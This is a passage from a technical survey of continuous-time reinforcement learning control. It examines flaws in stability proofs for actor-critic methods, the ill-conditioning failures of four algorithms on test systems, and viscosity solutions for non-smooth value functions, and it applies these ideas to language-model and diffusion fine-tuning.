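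The first is a memory of past measurements, which the critic's law uses alongside the current one so that learning can continue after the state has settled. The theorem requires the stored values of σ to include N linearly independent vectors, instead of requiring persistence of excitation. An engineer can check this condition during the run, whereas persistence of excitation concerns all future data. One stored measurement is enough for the one-variable example. A measurement taken at x = ½ under u = −3x has σ = −1 and keeps correcting the critic at the rate a₁/4 indefinitely.

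The second is a robustifying term, meant to overcome the leftover errors that produce the residual ball. The controller adds to each component of the action

η = −K‖x‖² / (A + ‖x‖²),

where K and A are positive. The term is zero at the target, approaches −K far from it, and is never positive.

### A push that always has the same direction

Osinenko, Yaremenko and Osokin (2021), in *A comment on stabilizing reinforcement learning*, object that this term can either increase or decrease the rate of change of the Lyapunov function V. With a single action, the term adds ∇Vᵀg·η to that rate. Because η is never positive, this contribution is negative only where ∇Vᵀg is positive.

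For the brick, ∇Vᵀg is 2q + 2√3v. When the brick is at rest at q = 1, this equals 2, and the additional force pushes the brick toward the target. When the brick is at rest at q = −1, it equals −2, but the additional force still points in the negative direction and pushes the brick farther from the target. To always lower V, the additional force would have to reverse direction when ∇Vᵀg changes sign.

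The proof loses this sign in one inequality, where Vamvoudakis and colleagues replace ∇Vᵀg with half of their upper bound on the length of ∇V. This treats the slope as if it always had its greatest size and a favourable sign. They also assume that ‖g‖ is below ½, so the true value of ∇Vᵀg is smaller than the replacement at every state. The proof therefore overstates how much the robustifying term helps wherever that term is not zero.

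Osinenko and colleagues give a counterexample in which learning is already complete. In physical terms, the system is a unit mass on a frictionless spring:

ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₁ + u, with running cost x₂² + u².

The function V = x₁² + x₂² solves the HJB equation, and the optimal action u = −x₂ works like friction. With this exact optimal actor, g = 1 for the velocity equation and A = 1, adding the robustifying term gives the closed loop

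ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₁ − x₂ − K‖x‖²/(1 + ‖x‖²).

V now changes at the rate −2x₂² − 2x₂K‖x‖²/(1 + ‖x‖²), which is positive when x₂ is negative and |x₂| is smaller than the added push, K‖x‖²/(1 + ‖x‖²). For K = 4 and x₁ = 0, V grows while x₂ lies between −3.732 and −0.268. Osinenko and colleagues print an interval that runs up to zero, which wrongly includes values of x₂ between −0.268 and 0, where the push is too weak to raise V. The correction does not affect their objection.

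Growth of V at some states would not by itself prove that the system fails to settle, because the state could still find its way back. Calculating the closed loop's rest points directly decides the matter. At rest x₂ is zero, so either x₁ is zero or

x₁² + Kx₁ + 1 = 0.

For K = 4 the solutions are −0.268 and −3.732. Near −0.268, small deviations have growth rates of 0.56 and −1.56, so this solution is a saddle and almost every nearby trajectory moves away from it. Near −3.732, small deviations oscillate and decay at the rate 0.5, so this solution is stable.

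If the mass starts at rest at x₁ = −0.5, it moves away from the target and settles at −3.732, where the push from the additional term balances the spring. Holding it there incurs a cost of 13.9 per unit of time indefinitely. Without that term, the optimal actor would have brought the mass to the target at a total cost of 0.25. The extra rest points disappear when K is below 2, but the theorem requires a large K.

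### The conditions on K and A

The mass on a spring does not contradict the theorem as stated, because it does not satisfy all the theorem's conditions. Its cost ignores position, so Q is not positive definite. It also sets g to 1 instead of less than ½ and places no limit on the action. The counterexample still shows that the robustifying term can ruin an optimal controller, and it locates the faulty step.

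The problem remains even when the first two conditions are met. For ẋ = −x + 0.4u with running cost 6x² + u², the optimal policy is u = −x and the value function is 2.5x². Here Q is positive definite and g is below ½. Adding the robustifying term with A = 1 and K = 8.75 creates rest points at −0.5 and −2. A state that starts at −1 moves to −2 and stays there.

The theorem also sets a condition on K and A, which neither example meets. Rearranged, the condition requires the size of the push, K‖x‖²/(A + ‖x‖²), to be at least a positive number that depends on the approximation errors, the action limit and the bounds on the basis functions. This must hold everywhere in the region Ω, which contains the target. The push is zero at the target, so no constants K and A can satisfy the condition, and the theorem never applies.

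Vamvoudakis and colleagues call K a function in one remark. If K could vary with the state, it would have to grow without limit near the target, and the controller would keep pushing however close the state came. The required push is also larger than the actuator can deliver. The formula for the positive number, combined with the theorem's lower limit on the size of the actor's basis functions, makes the push more than six times ū. Vamvoudakis and colleagues give no values of K or A for their simulations, so the simulations do not show whether they found a workable choice in practice.

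The treatment of the critic has a separate weakness. Osinenko and colleagues raise a second objection about the critic's Hamiltonian, the expression in braces in the HJB equation. The convergence proof relies on this expression being zero, up to approximation error, at the ideal weights and for whatever action the controller took. With the quadratic cost of the earlier examples, its value there is

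(u − u*)ᵀR(u − u*),

which is zero only if the action was optimal. The 2010 proof keeps this discrepancy as the term ¼W̃₂ᵀDW̃₂, but the later proof leaves it out.

The omission matters because of the memory. In the one-variable example, a measurement stored under u = −3x pulls the critic toward 2.5 for as long as it stays in the memory. Once the state has settled, the current data no longer influence the critic, so it converges to 2.5, and an actor that copies it ends with a gain of 2.5 instead of 2.414. The resulting cost is only 0.1% above the optimum, but the weight errors do not converge to zero, contrary to the theorem. Measurements taken under a worse policy, or with probing noise in the action, would cause a larger error.

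Vamvoudakis and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. *A framework for online, stabilizing reinforcement learning* (2022) offers an alternative to the robustifying term. It starts from a controller that already stabilizes the system and a Lyapunov function that proves it. As in policy iteration, the designer must find such a controller before learning begins.

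## Four algorithms tested on a two-variable system

The theorem for the 2010 actor-critic doesn't specify the number of basis functions or the probing signal, so the engineer has to choose them. To see what happens when someone has to make these choices, Wallace and Si ran that algorithm and three other leading continuous-time methods on a simulated two-variable system with a known optimal value function, and then on a cart that balances a pendulum. Each method has a theorem that, with enough basis functions, its critic and policy end up within any chosen distance of the optimum everywhere in a bounded region.

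### The four methods

Integral reinforcement learning, which Vrabie and Lewis published in 2009, is policy iteration with measured costs. While the system runs under a fixed policy, the policy's value function drops over any time interval by exactly the cost accumulated in that interval. Each interval gives one linear equation for the critic's weights, and least squares finds the weights once there are enough intervals. The designer needs to know g but not f. The equations hold only for the policy's own actions, so the designer cannot add probing noise.

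Robust adaptive dynamic programming (robust ADP), from 2014, allows noise. It records one batch of data under an initial policy and reuses it at every iteration to solve for the critic's and actor's weights together. It needs neither f nor g. Continuous-time value iteration, from 2022, also learns from a single batch and trains a third network to approximate the Hamiltonian.

Synchronous policy iteration is the 2010 actor-critic. Wallace and Si could not run it as published because they found no values of a₂, F₁ and F₂ that kept both the state and the weights stable. They instead used a modified actor law from code the algorithm's designers had written for an earlier version. The modified law replaces F₂Ŵ₂ − F₁σ̄ᵀŴ₁ with F₂(Ŵ₂ − Ŵ₁). This change matters most near the target, where σ̄ is close to zero and the published law shrinks the actor's weights toward zero. The modified law pulls them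 toward the critic's weights instead. The 2010 theorem does not cover the modified law, so a failure of this version would not contradict the theorem.

### Condition numbers

All of these methods except synchronous policy iteration find their weights by solving linear equations built from measurements. The condition number of these equations, ideally 1, is the largest possible ratio of the relative error in the weights to the relative error in the measured costs.

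The one-variable system ẋ = x + u under the policy u = −3x shows how the number can rise. Its value function is 2.5x². Suppose the critic has two basis functions, x² and x⁴, with weights c₁ and c₂, so the correct weights are 2.5 and 0. An engineer records the cost while the state falls from 1 to ½, and again while it falls from ½ to ¼. The equations are

0.75c₁ + 0.9375c₂ = 1.875

0.1875c₁ + 0.0586c₂ = 0.46875,

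and their condition number is 11. If the second cost measurement is 1% too high, the solution is c₁ = 2.53 and c₂ = −0.03, which is nearly right.

If the recording instead starts at 1/16 and the state again halves twice, the condition number is 1,160, because x⁴ is so small relative to x² that the data barely constrain its weight. The same 1% error now gives c₁ = 2.53 and c₂ = −6.83. This critic is accurate near the target but negative wherever |x| exceeds 0.61. The improvement formula turns it into a policy that fails to stabilize the system from any state beyond 0.34.

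Integral reinforcement learning is especially prone to this problem. Without probing noise, each new policy brings the state closer to the target, and the data get worse just as the weights should be converging. In one of Wallace and Si's runs, the condition number rose from about 10 to almost 10,000 in five iterations. Vrabie and Lewis had avoided this by restarting the system from random states at each iteration, which an engineer cannot do with a running machine.

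### From three basis functions to seven

The test system, which also comes from Vrabie and Lewis, is

ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₂ + 2x₂³

ẋ₂ = −½(x₁ + x₂) + ½x₂(1 + 2x₂²) sin²x₁ + u sin x₁,

with running cost x₁² + x₂² + 2x₂⁴ + u². The optimal value function is ½x₁² + x₂² + x₂⁴. Wallace and Si describe the target as unstable without control, but this is a mistake. The linearized system has eigenvalues −0.75 ± 0.66i, so from nearby states the system returns to the target by itself.

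Wallace and Si started each method from 80 states on a grid between −1 and 1 in both variables, with probing noises of 5 cos t, 10 cos t and 20 cos t. The first critic had only the three functions it needed, x₁², x₂² and x₂⁴. The second also had x₁x₂, whose correct weight is zero. The third had seven functions (x₁², x₂², x₁x₂, x₁⁴, x₁³x₂, x₁²x₂² and x₁x₂³) but lacked x₂⁴, so it could only approximate the solution. They consider the third case the realistic one because a designer does not normally know the form of the solution.

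| Method | 3 functions | 4 functions | 7 functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integral reinforcement learning | Weight error below 10⁻⁹; mean condition number about 10⁵ | Weight error below 10⁻⁹; condition number 5.6 × 10⁵ | Weights diverge; condition number 5.8 × 10¹¹ |
| Synchronous policy iteration | Weights converge | Weight error at most 0.05 | State diverges after about 35 seconds |
| Robust ADP | Accurate except with the largest noise (mean weight error 6.8) | Accurate except with the largest noise (mean weight error 2.9) | Weights converge, but to values that depend on the starting state |
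| Continuous-time value iteration | Mostly accurate, after a change to the largest noise | No convergence with the largest noise | Weights diverge at every setting tried |

The seven functions could have represented a good critic. For example, their best fit over the square gives 1.74 at the state (0, 1), where the true value is 2. Integral reinforcement learning and robust ADP both ran to the end, but in the run that Wallace and Si plot, neither final critic was positive definite, so neither could serve as a Lyapunov function.

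Integral reinforcement learning went wrong in the fourth-degree part of the critic. Across the 80 starting states, the weights of x₁², x₂² and x₁x₂ barely varied and averaged ½, 1 and roughly 0, which are the correct values, but the four weights of the fourth-degree functions varied widely. As in the one-variable example, data from near the target had determined the quadratic part of the critic but barely constrained the rest.

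Synchronous policy iteration failed differently. At 35 seconds its weights still defined a stabilizing policy, which Wallace and Si confirmed by freezing the weights and removing the noise. Soon afterwards the actor could no longer counteract the noise, and the state diverged. Reducing the noise did not help, because the state still eventually diverged at amplitudes of about 3.5 and above, and learning stopped below that level.

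Poor conditioning, to which Wallace and Si attribute most of these failures, cannot fully explain them. With four functions, integral reinforcement learning found the weights almost perfectly at a condition number of 5.6 × 10⁵, whereas robust ADP failed with seven functions at a condition number of only 155. A condition number multiplies any existing error. The first two critics could represent the solution exactly and the simulations were precise, so there was very little error to multiply. The third critic was wrong by around a tenth at some states even at its best, and multiplying an error of that size by 155 is more than enough to ruin the result.

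A later test ruled out the missing function as a possible cause. In an appendix, *Integral Performance Approximation for Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning Control* (Wallace and Si, 2025) uses a two-variable system from the 2010 work, with value function ½x₁² + x₂². All four methods found the correct weights with the three quadratic functions. Wallace and Si then added the five fourth-degree functions. The critic could still represent the solution exactly, but all four methods failed. The weights diverged in both integral reinforcement learning, after two iterations, and value iteration. Synchronous policy iteration lost control of the state after 6.75 seconds. Robust ADP converged to the wrong weights, with nonzero values for all five unnecessary functions.

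The probing signal may partly explain this result. Three of the methods received 5 cos t, which has a single frequency. If the system responded linearly, the state would settle onto an ellipse, where only five of the eight functions are independent, so the data could not determine all eight weights. The real response is nonlinear, so the data are more varied, but a signal with several frequencies might still have worked better. In the first experiment, Wallace and Si got value iteration to converge with the largest noise by adding a small, slower cosine.

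### The cart and pendulum

The second system is a 1 kg cart that balances a 0.1 kg pendulum half a metre long. Its four state variables are the cart's position and speed and the pendulum's angle and angular speed. Wallace and Si gave the critic all ten quadratic terms in these variables. Their initial policy came from the standard linear design for the upright position and kept the pendulum up even with probing noise of amplitude 5.

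None of the four methods improved on it. With the cart starting one metre from its target and the pendulum tilted by 15 degrees, integral reinforcement learning produced a destabilizing policy after two iterations, with a condition number of about 10⁶. Robust ADP never produced a stabilizing controller, and its condition number exceeded 10⁸. Value iteration's weights diverged.

Synchronous policy iteration hardly changed its weights, because the critic's update law divides by (1 + σᵀσ)². When ‖σ‖ is large, the critic corrects an error along σ at a rate of about a₁/‖σ‖², so at ‖σ‖ = 100 the rate is about a₁/10,000. Wallace and Si raised a₁ from 10 to 1,000 without success. They also raised the noise amplitude to 7.5, above which the initial policy could no longer keep the pendulum upright.

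### Why "enough" basis functions may not help

These failures don't contradict any theorem, because the proofs don't establish how many basis functions are enough. If a design fails with seven, an engineer cannot use the proofs to work out how many it needs.

Adding functions also makes persistence of excitation harder to achieve, because each new function adds a direction in which the data must vary. A lower bound of 10⁻¹² on this variation would satisfy the condition, but tiny errors in the data could then change the weights completely.

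The problem appears even with ideal data. Suppose a critic for a one-variable system uses the functions x², x⁴, x⁶ and so on, and the data are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The condition number for fitting the weights is 7 with two functions, 46 with three and about 280 with four. Orthogonal polynomials would avoid this growth for evenly spread data, but a working controller concentrates the data near the target. A usable design needs enough functions to represent the solution, but not so many that the data can't determine their weights. The theorems do not guarantee that such a number exists.

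The proofs for integral reinforcement learning also assume that the measured costs are exact. In practice, a computer estimates the accumulated cost from a finite number of state samples. Cao and Pan (2024), in *Impact of Computation in Integral Reinforcement Learning for Continuous-Time Control*, found that the choice of estimation rule can significantly affect the final controller, because errors in the evaluation step change how policy iteration converges. For the trapezoidal rule, which joins the samples with straight lines, they prove a local convergence rate of N⁻², where N is the number of evenly spaced samples. Doubling N cuts this error to about a quarter, but a large condition number can still magnify the remaining error.

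### Later algorithms with a quadratic critic

Wallace and Si then developed methods that don't require choosing a basis, because the critic is always xᵀPx, a quadratic function of the state. Their first test case, described in *Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2023), was a simulated hypersonic aircraft that cruises at 15 times the speed of sound. The aircraft's nose tends to pitch up, so the controller must react quickly. But when the elevator raises the nose, the aircraft first loses some lift, which limits how fast the controller can act.

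On this model, integral reinforcement learning reached a condition number of 5 × 10¹⁷. Ordinary computer arithmetic carries about 16 digits, so the computed weights may have no correct digits. Allowing probing noise and reusing one batch of data reduced the condition number to 7.5 × 10⁶. Two further changes brought it to 123 for the aircraft's speed and about 4,800 for its flight path.

One of these changes was to excite the system through its commands. A good controller suppresses disturbances to the action, including probing noise. In the flight-path loop, the controller weakened the noise by a factor of at least about 20. If the engineer instead commands a slowly varying speed or flight angle, the controller itself moves the aircraft to follow it. This reduced the condition number roughly tenfold before the second change was made. Wallace and Si (2024) later built a method around such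 commands in *A New, Physics-Informed Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning Algorithm with Performance Guarantees*.

The other change was to split control of the aircraft into two loops, one for speed and one for flight path. A single critic for the whole system has 21 weights, whereas the separate critics have 3 and 10. The split works because the two loops affect each other only weakly. Many other systems are harder to separate.

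Differences in scale can also raise the condition number. *Modulation-Enhanced Excitation for Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Symmetric Kronecker Products* (Wallace and Si, 2023) gives an example where one state variable moves about ten times less than the other and the condition number reaches 138. The paper's remedy is to rescale the variables, but rescaling adds no information. In the one-variable example, replacing x⁴ with 256x⁴ lowers the condition number from 1,160 to 11, yet the 1% measurement error still produces the same wrong critic.

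The 2025 method, Integral Performance Approximation (IPA), also replaces the policy with its linear part when it calculates the cost. A single recorded trajectory can then supply the data for every iteration. The designer must provide a stabilizing initial policy and a model of the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, and the trajectory must determine all the critic's weights. The last condition is easy to check by calculating the rank of a matrix.

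Under these conditions, Wallace and Si prove that IPA produces the same sequence of matrices P as Kleinman's algorithm applied to the system's linearization at the target. IPA therefore converges as Kleinman's algorithm does, and each policy stabilizes the nonlinear system near the target. The theorem does not establish how large this neighbourhood is. An engineer with an exact model could compute the same P from the linearization without collecting data, so learning is useful mainly when the model is somewhat wrong.

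The simulations suggest that learning helps when the model is wrong. In the 2023 tests, Wallace and Si reduced the aircraft's main lift coefficient by 25% but kept the old model in the learning algorithm. The initial controller took 16.8 seconds to settle after a one-degree change of flight path. The learned controller took 10.3 seconds, close to the 10.0 seconds of the optimal linear controller for the altered aircraft.

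IPA met every performance criterion on the aircraft model, even with the same 25% error. Wallace and Si compared it with fitted value iteration, which trains a deep network as the critic. IPA trained on 30 data samples in under 3 seconds, while fitted value iteration used 173 million samples and took more than an hour. IPA's average cost was 24.7, and the two versions of fitted value iteration averaged 29.8 and 33.4. With the 25% error, IPA averaged 32.5 and the other two averaged 63.8 and 74.2. However, the deep networks had trained only on the unaltered model, whereas IPA is designed to learn from the real system's data.

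The aircraft test also suits a quadratic critic. The starting speeds were within 100 feet per second of the cruising speed of 15,060, and the flight angles were within one degree of level, so the aircraft stayed close to the state at which the linearization is exact. Swinging a pendulum upright from hanging straight down is a harder test of the approximation. With an accurate model, IPA brought the pendulum upright, but its average cost was 12.1, compared with 9.0 for the better version of fitted value iteration. IPA's critic overestimated the cost by an average of 9.9 across the tested states.

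## Problems without smooth dynamics

The actor-critic theorem of 2010 assumes that the optimal value function is smooth, and every ADP method so far computes its actions from the value function's gradient. Even a problem with one state variable can lack this gradient. Suppose a point between −1 and 1 must leave that interval as fast as possible, at a speed of at most 1. The system is ẋ = u with |u| ≤ 1, and the running cost is 1. The best policy heads for the nearer end at full speed, so the value function is

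V(x) = 1 − |x|,

which has a corner at 0.

The HJB equation for this problem is 0 = min over u of {1 + V′(x)u}. The minimum lies at u = 1 or u = −1, whichever opposes the slope, so the equation reduces to

|V′(x)| = 1, with V = 0 at both ends.

No function with a gradient everywhere can solve this equation. A smooth curve that is zero at both ends must be level somewhere in between, and the equation does not allow a slope of 0. If we accept functions that satisfy the equation at all but a few points, there are infinitely many solutions. One is the zigzag W(x) = min(|x|, 1 − |x|), which is zero at the centre, rises to ½ on either side and falls to zero again at the ends.

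A controller using W would send every state within ½ of the centre to the centre and hold it there, so half of the starting states would never leave the interval. The function −V also satisfies the equation, and its policy keeps every state inside the interval.

### Training a critic on the residual

Many neural solvers train a critic to make the residual, here |V′| − 1, small at randomly sampled points. A random point almost never lands on a corner, but a smooth network has to round each corner over some width ℓ, and the slope passes through zero there. If the slope changes evenly across that width, each corner adds ℓ/6 to the mean squared residual, or 0.0017 for ℓ = 0.01. The network can reduce this contribution by sharpening the corner, even if the solution is wrong. V and −V have the same loss because the residual depends only on the size of the slope.

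Gradient descent stops once the residual is zero, even at a wrong solution. *When does least-squares residual minimization solve a differential equation?* (Esteve-Yagüe, Tsai and Osher, 2026) shows that functions with zero residual are stationary points of the loss whether their corners point up or down. In *Viscosity-Informed Generative Actor-Critic for High-Dimensional Stochastic Optimal Control* (Golpashin, Puthumanaillam and colleagues, 2026), six of ten networks trained on the same equation over the interval from 0 to 1 reached wrong solutions. After a change of variables, five of ten still did. In the plotted run, the network converged to −V.

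In *Low Residuals, Wrong Value*, Jimenez, Tejerina-Pérez and colleagues (2026) found a higher failure rate in a pursuit game with a known value function. A pursuer with speed 1.2 chases an evader with speed 1 around a circle, or through a two- or four-dimensional space that likewise wraps around. The value is the time until capture, up to a time limit. A standard network that received positions as sines and cosines reached a zigzag solution in all 30 runs. In the median run, the network's output was within 5% of the true value at 44% of states on the circle and 16% of states in four dimensions.

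The loss was not a reliable sign of failure. In two dimensions, the lowest loss among the wrong runs was 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, while another design, whose ten runs were all correct, had a median loss of 4.8 × 10⁻⁵, including one extra penalty term. Jimenez and colleagues trace the problem to the start of training, when the network's output is a small random ripple. The quickest way to reduce the residual is to steepen each part of the ripple in the direction it already slopes. Removing a fold later would require flattening a whole region first, which would raise the loss. A network given the distance between the players as an input found the right solution in all 30 runs.

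### Viscosity solutions

The theory of viscosity solutions provides a rule for choosing among these functions. It tests a continuous function V by comparing it with smooth functions φ that touch it at a single point. For the exit problem, the rule has two parts:

- if φ touches V from below, then |φ′| ≥ 1 at that point;
- if φ touches V from above, then |φ′| ≤ 1 at that point.

Where V is differentiable, φ has the same slope as V, so the two conditions together give |V′| = 1. At the peak of 1 − |x|, smooth functions can touch only from above, with slopes between −1 and 1, so the peak satisfies both conditions. W violates the condition for functions touching from below, because the constant function 0 touches it from below at the centre with slope 0.

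The name comes from another way to select the same solution. Adding a little random noise to the motion adds a term νV″ to the HJB equation, similar to the term for viscosity in equations of fluid flow. The exit problem then has the smooth solution

V(x) = 1 − |x| − ν(e^(−|x|/ν) − e^(−1/ν)).

The solution's value at the centre is 0.90 for ν = 0.1 and 0.99 for ν = 0.01. As the noise vanishes, the solution approaches 1 − |x|. *Finite-difference least square methods for solving Hamilton-Jacobi equations using neural networks* (2024) describes the viscosity solution as this limit.

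Crandall, Ishii and Lions present general existence and uniqueness theorems for viscosity solutions in *User's guide to viscosity solutions of second order partial differential equations*. Golpashin and colleagues state conditions under which the optimal value function is the only continuous viscosity solution of its HJB equation. These include Lipschitz dynamics, a bounded set of actions, a well-behaved boundary, and either discounting or noise in every direction.

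There are several ways to build the rule into training. One replaces the derivative with a finite step h. Away from the ends, the exit problem then becomes

V(x) = h + min{V(x − h), V(x + h)},

which is the Bellman equation for a point that moves a distance h at a time. The true value function satisfies it even at the peak. At the centre, however, W is 0 while the right-hand side is 2h. The mismatch extends over a band of width 2h, so the network can't hide it by sharpening the corner. *Solving Hamilton-Jacobi equations by residual minimization of monotone finite-difference discretizations* (2026) applies this approach in four and eight dimensions. Training begins with a step of 0.1 and later switches to a more accurate scheme that would not reliably find the right solution from the start.

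Golpashin and colleagues instead train an extra network to search for touching functions that break the rule, and they penalize the critic for each violation. All ten of their runs on the exit problem found the right solution, but their convergence theorem assumes that the penalty goes to zero and that the extra network finds nearly exact points of contact. Even then, the theorem establishes the inequalities only for the kinds of touching function that the method samples.

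An engineer can also check a finished critic by comparing V(x + h) + V(x − h) with 2V(x). The sum exceeds 2V(x) by an amount proportional to h at a valley, but by at most an amount proportional to h² where V is smooth. This test detected the zigzag solutions of Jimenez and colleagues without using the true values. It requires the Hamiltonian to be convex in the slope, which it often isn't when two players oppose each other.

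### Discontinuous policies

Finding the viscosity solution does not restore the assumptions of the ADP theorems. In the exit problem, the optimal action jumps from −1 to 1 at the centre. If a continuous policy is zero at some point, a state that starts there never leaves. Otherwise, the policy must move in the same direction everywhere. If it always moves right, it takes 1.99 units of time to leave from −0.99, when moving left would take 0.01.

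The critic has a similar problem. The true slope jumps from 1 to −1 at the corner, while the slope of a critic with smooth basis functions must pass through every value in between. The error in the critic's slope near the corner is therefore at least 1, however many basis functions it has. The 2010 theorem requires this error to become small as the number of basis functions grows.

Some systems with perfectly smooth dynamics have no continuous stabilizing policy at all. Sontag, in *Stability and Stabilization*, gives the example of a shopping cart with position (x₁, x₂) and orientation θ:

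ẋ₁ = u₁ cos θ, ẋ₂ = u₁ sin θ, θ̇ = u₂.

The cart can reach any position by turning and driving, but it can't slide sideways. Roger Brockett proved that a continuous policy can stabilize a target only if the system can produce every sufficiently small velocity from states and actions near the target. Near θ = 0, the cart can't produce a velocity with ẋ₁ = 0 and ẋ₂ ≠ 0, because ẋ₁ = 0 requires u₁ = 0, which also makes ẋ₂ = 0.

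The cart satisfies the policy-iteration theorem's conditions on the dynamics, since f is zero and g is smooth. But policy iteration can't start, because no admissible policy exists. The optimal value function also can't be smooth for any cost of the form used in ADP, because the optimal-control formula would then produce a continuous stabilizing policy, and the cart has none.

Sontag explains that if suitable actions can bring a system to rest from every state without large detours, a discontinuous policy can stabilize it. But where the policy is discontinuous, the usual theorems do not guarantee that the system's differential equation has a solution. *Discontinuous Dynamical Systems* (2009) is a tutorial on how to define solutions and analyze stability for such systems.

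In practice, a continuous actor can come close to a discontinuous policy by switching very quickly. Golpashin and colleagues trained one to bring an oscillator to rest in the shortest time with a limited force. From one starting state it took 3.814 time units, less than the optimum of 3.837 because its target was a small disc instead of a point. The critic was less accurate, with errors of up to 0.81 time units compared with a solution computed on a grid.

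### Contact and impact

When a robot's foot hits the ground, the foot's velocity changes almost instantly. Engineers model this as a hybrid system, which follows a differential equation most of the time and jumps when it reaches certain states. *Accelerated Continuous-Time Approximate Dynamic Programming via Data-Assisted Hybrid Control* (Ochoa and Poveda, 2022) specifies such a system with a rule for continuous motion, a rule for jumps, and the set of states where each rule applies.

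Suppose the frictionless brick from the first section has a wall at q = −0.1 and bounces back with half its speed. A brick that arrives with velocity −1 leaves with velocity 0.5. Under the policy that was optimal without the wall, the old value function drops from 1.95 to 0.35 at the impact. It still works as a Lyapunov function, because it falls during the motion and every impact at this wall lowers it further. But it is no longer the correct value function. Just before the impact, the remaining cost is already 0.35. A correct critic must satisfy

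V(−0.1, v) = V(−0.1, −v/2) for v < 0,

which connects two separate states and does not appear in the HJB equation.

Other impacts are harder to handle. A robot whose foot just clears a step and one whose foot just catches it start from almost the same state, but the first may keep walking while the second falls. The value function can then jump, so it isn't even a continuous viscosity solution.

Ochoa and Poveda prove a boundedness result for a hybrid actor-critic whose critic builds up momentum as it learns and periodically resets it. These resets are jumps in the learning algorithm, while the controlled system remains smooth. They also assume a differentiable value function and a set of recorded optimal actions. The result therefore doesn't cover a robot whose velocity jumps.

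Reinforcement learning can nevertheless train walking robots in simulation. Golpashin and colleagues compared their method with PPO on tasks that involve contact, which they place outside the scope of their theorem. Without disturbances, a simulated humanoid earned similar average rewards with PPO (5,342) and their method (5,579). With random disturbances, PPO's average fell to 2,216 and theirs fell to 4,931. This is evidence that their method is more robust to one kind of disturbance, but it doesn't establish stability.

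### Text generation

A language model's state changes by a whole token at a time, so V has no gradient with respect to the state and there is no HJB equation. The model represents tokens as vectors, and one can differentiate with respect to those. But most points between two token vectors don't correspond to any text, and the gradient at one token may not predict the effect of replacing it with another.

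The Bellman equation still holds, and it has only one solution if the text has a maximum length. The value of a finished answer is its reward, and we can use the equation to work backwards from these rewards to the value of every unfinished text. A discrete problem of this kind therefore needs no viscosity rule.

A critic can be wrong even when its average Bellman error is small. Suppose a model always answers a certain prompt correctly after 1,000 tokens, for a reward of 1, while its critic outputs 0.5 for every unfinished text. The critic satisfies the Bellman equation at every step except the last, so its mean squared Bellman error is only 0.00025, although its value is wrong by 0.5 at every step.

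Policy-gradient methods need a different kind of smoothness, with respect to the network's parameters θ. The expected reward is

J(θ) = Σ p_θ(y) r(y),

where the sum runs over all possible answers y, p_θ(y) is the probability of an answer and r(y) is its reward. Even if r is always 0 or 1, J is smooth as long as the probabilities are. Suppose an answer consists of one token, and the model picks the correct one with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Then J = p, its gradient is p(1 − p), and the gradient never changes faster than L = 0.096 per unit of θ.

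Many convergence proofs use such a bound L. An exact gradient step with learning rate η raises J by at least η(1 − Lη/2) times the squared norm of the gradient. If η is below 2/L, J rises at every step, and since J can't exceed 1, the gradient must approach zero. A deep network with smooth activation functions has such a bound as long as its weights stay within a bounded region.

These proofs establish convergence to a stationary point, which may be far from the best policy. At θ = −10, both J and its gradient are about 0.000045, so learning has almost stopped although the model is almost always wrong. If the model always chose the more likely token instead of sampling randomly, J would jump from 0 to 1 at θ = 0 and have a gradient of zero everywhere else.

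Esteve-Yagüe and colleagues describe a related problem in neural solvers, where the gradient computed from sampled points can be zero even when the true gradient is not. This can happen when the residual has jumps that move as the parameters change. The policy-gradient formula avoids this problem because it never differentiates the reward or the system, so it also works when the dynamics are not smooth, such as when a robot's foot hits the ground.

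### Diffusion models

Diffusion models, which generate most AI images, are much closer to the systems of control theory. The model starts from random noise and gradually removes it, guided by a learned function known as the score, which points toward more probable images. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scores as Actions*, treat the score as the action in a continuous-time control problem. In simplified notation, the image X evolves as

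dX = [f(t, X) + g(t)²a] dt + g(t) dB,

where a is the score and B is Brownian motion, the continuous-time counterpart of a random walk. Apart from the noise and the dependence on time, this is the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u from ADP.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Score as Action*, use this formulation to fine-tune Stable Diffusion v1.5, a widely used image generator. The finished image earns a reward for matching its prompt. A penalty keeps the new model close to the original one, and they show that it equals a running cost of (β/2)g²‖a − a₀‖², where a₀ is the original score. The cost of the action is therefore quadratic, as in ADP. With V now a reward to maximize, the HJB equation is

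0 = ∂V/∂t + max over a of { ∇Vᵀ(f + g²a) + ½g²ΔV − (β/2)g²‖a − a₀‖² },

where ΔV is the sum of the second derivatives of V. Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives

a* = a₀ + ∇V/β.

This is the counterpart of the ADP formula for optimal control. The best score is the original score plus a correction toward images with a higher expected reward. Zhao and colleagues set β to 5 × 10⁻⁵, so the formula would multiply the slope of V, and any error in it, by 20,000.

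The noise also reduces the problem of multiple solutions. For controlled systems with noise, a solution of the HJB equation with continuous second derivatives is the true value function under mild conditions, as Cohen, Hebner and colleagues (2026) note in *Neural Actor-Critic Methods for Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman PDEs*. Zhao and colleagues still fit their critic to the total rewards of sampled runs rather than to the HJB equation, because the second derivatives make the equation's loss hard to optimize. Their critic first predicts the finished image from the noisy one and scores that prediction, and a second network corrects the score. This design reduced the critic's mean squared error from 2.63 to 0.29.

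The actor uses a continuous-time version of PPO, which uses data from the current policy to approximate the expected reward and updates the policy to increase that approximation. Zhao and colleagues prove that the approximation's error is at most a constant times the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the old and new policies, added up over the run. The proof assumes that rewards and advantages are bounded and that the policies do not differ too much.

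This bound alone doesn't guarantee improvement. For small updates, KL divergence grows with the square of the step size, so its square root shrinks only as fast as the expected gain. The approximation has the same gradient as the true objective, so a small enough exact gradient step still helps, but the theorem gives no threshold for the step size. The result is also about reward, not stability in the control engineer's sense. Image generation stops after a fixed time and has no resting state to maintain.

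The continuous-time approach had a practical advantage in the tests because its results depended less on the number of denoising steps used to generate an image. After Stable Diffusion v1.4 was fine-tuned on one prompt with a discrete-time method using 50 steps, its average reward rose by 0.046 when it generated images in 50 steps, but by less than 0.016 when it used 100. With the continuous-time method on version 1.5, the reward curves for 25, 50 and 100 steps almost coincided after 20 training passes.

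## Deep networks as critics

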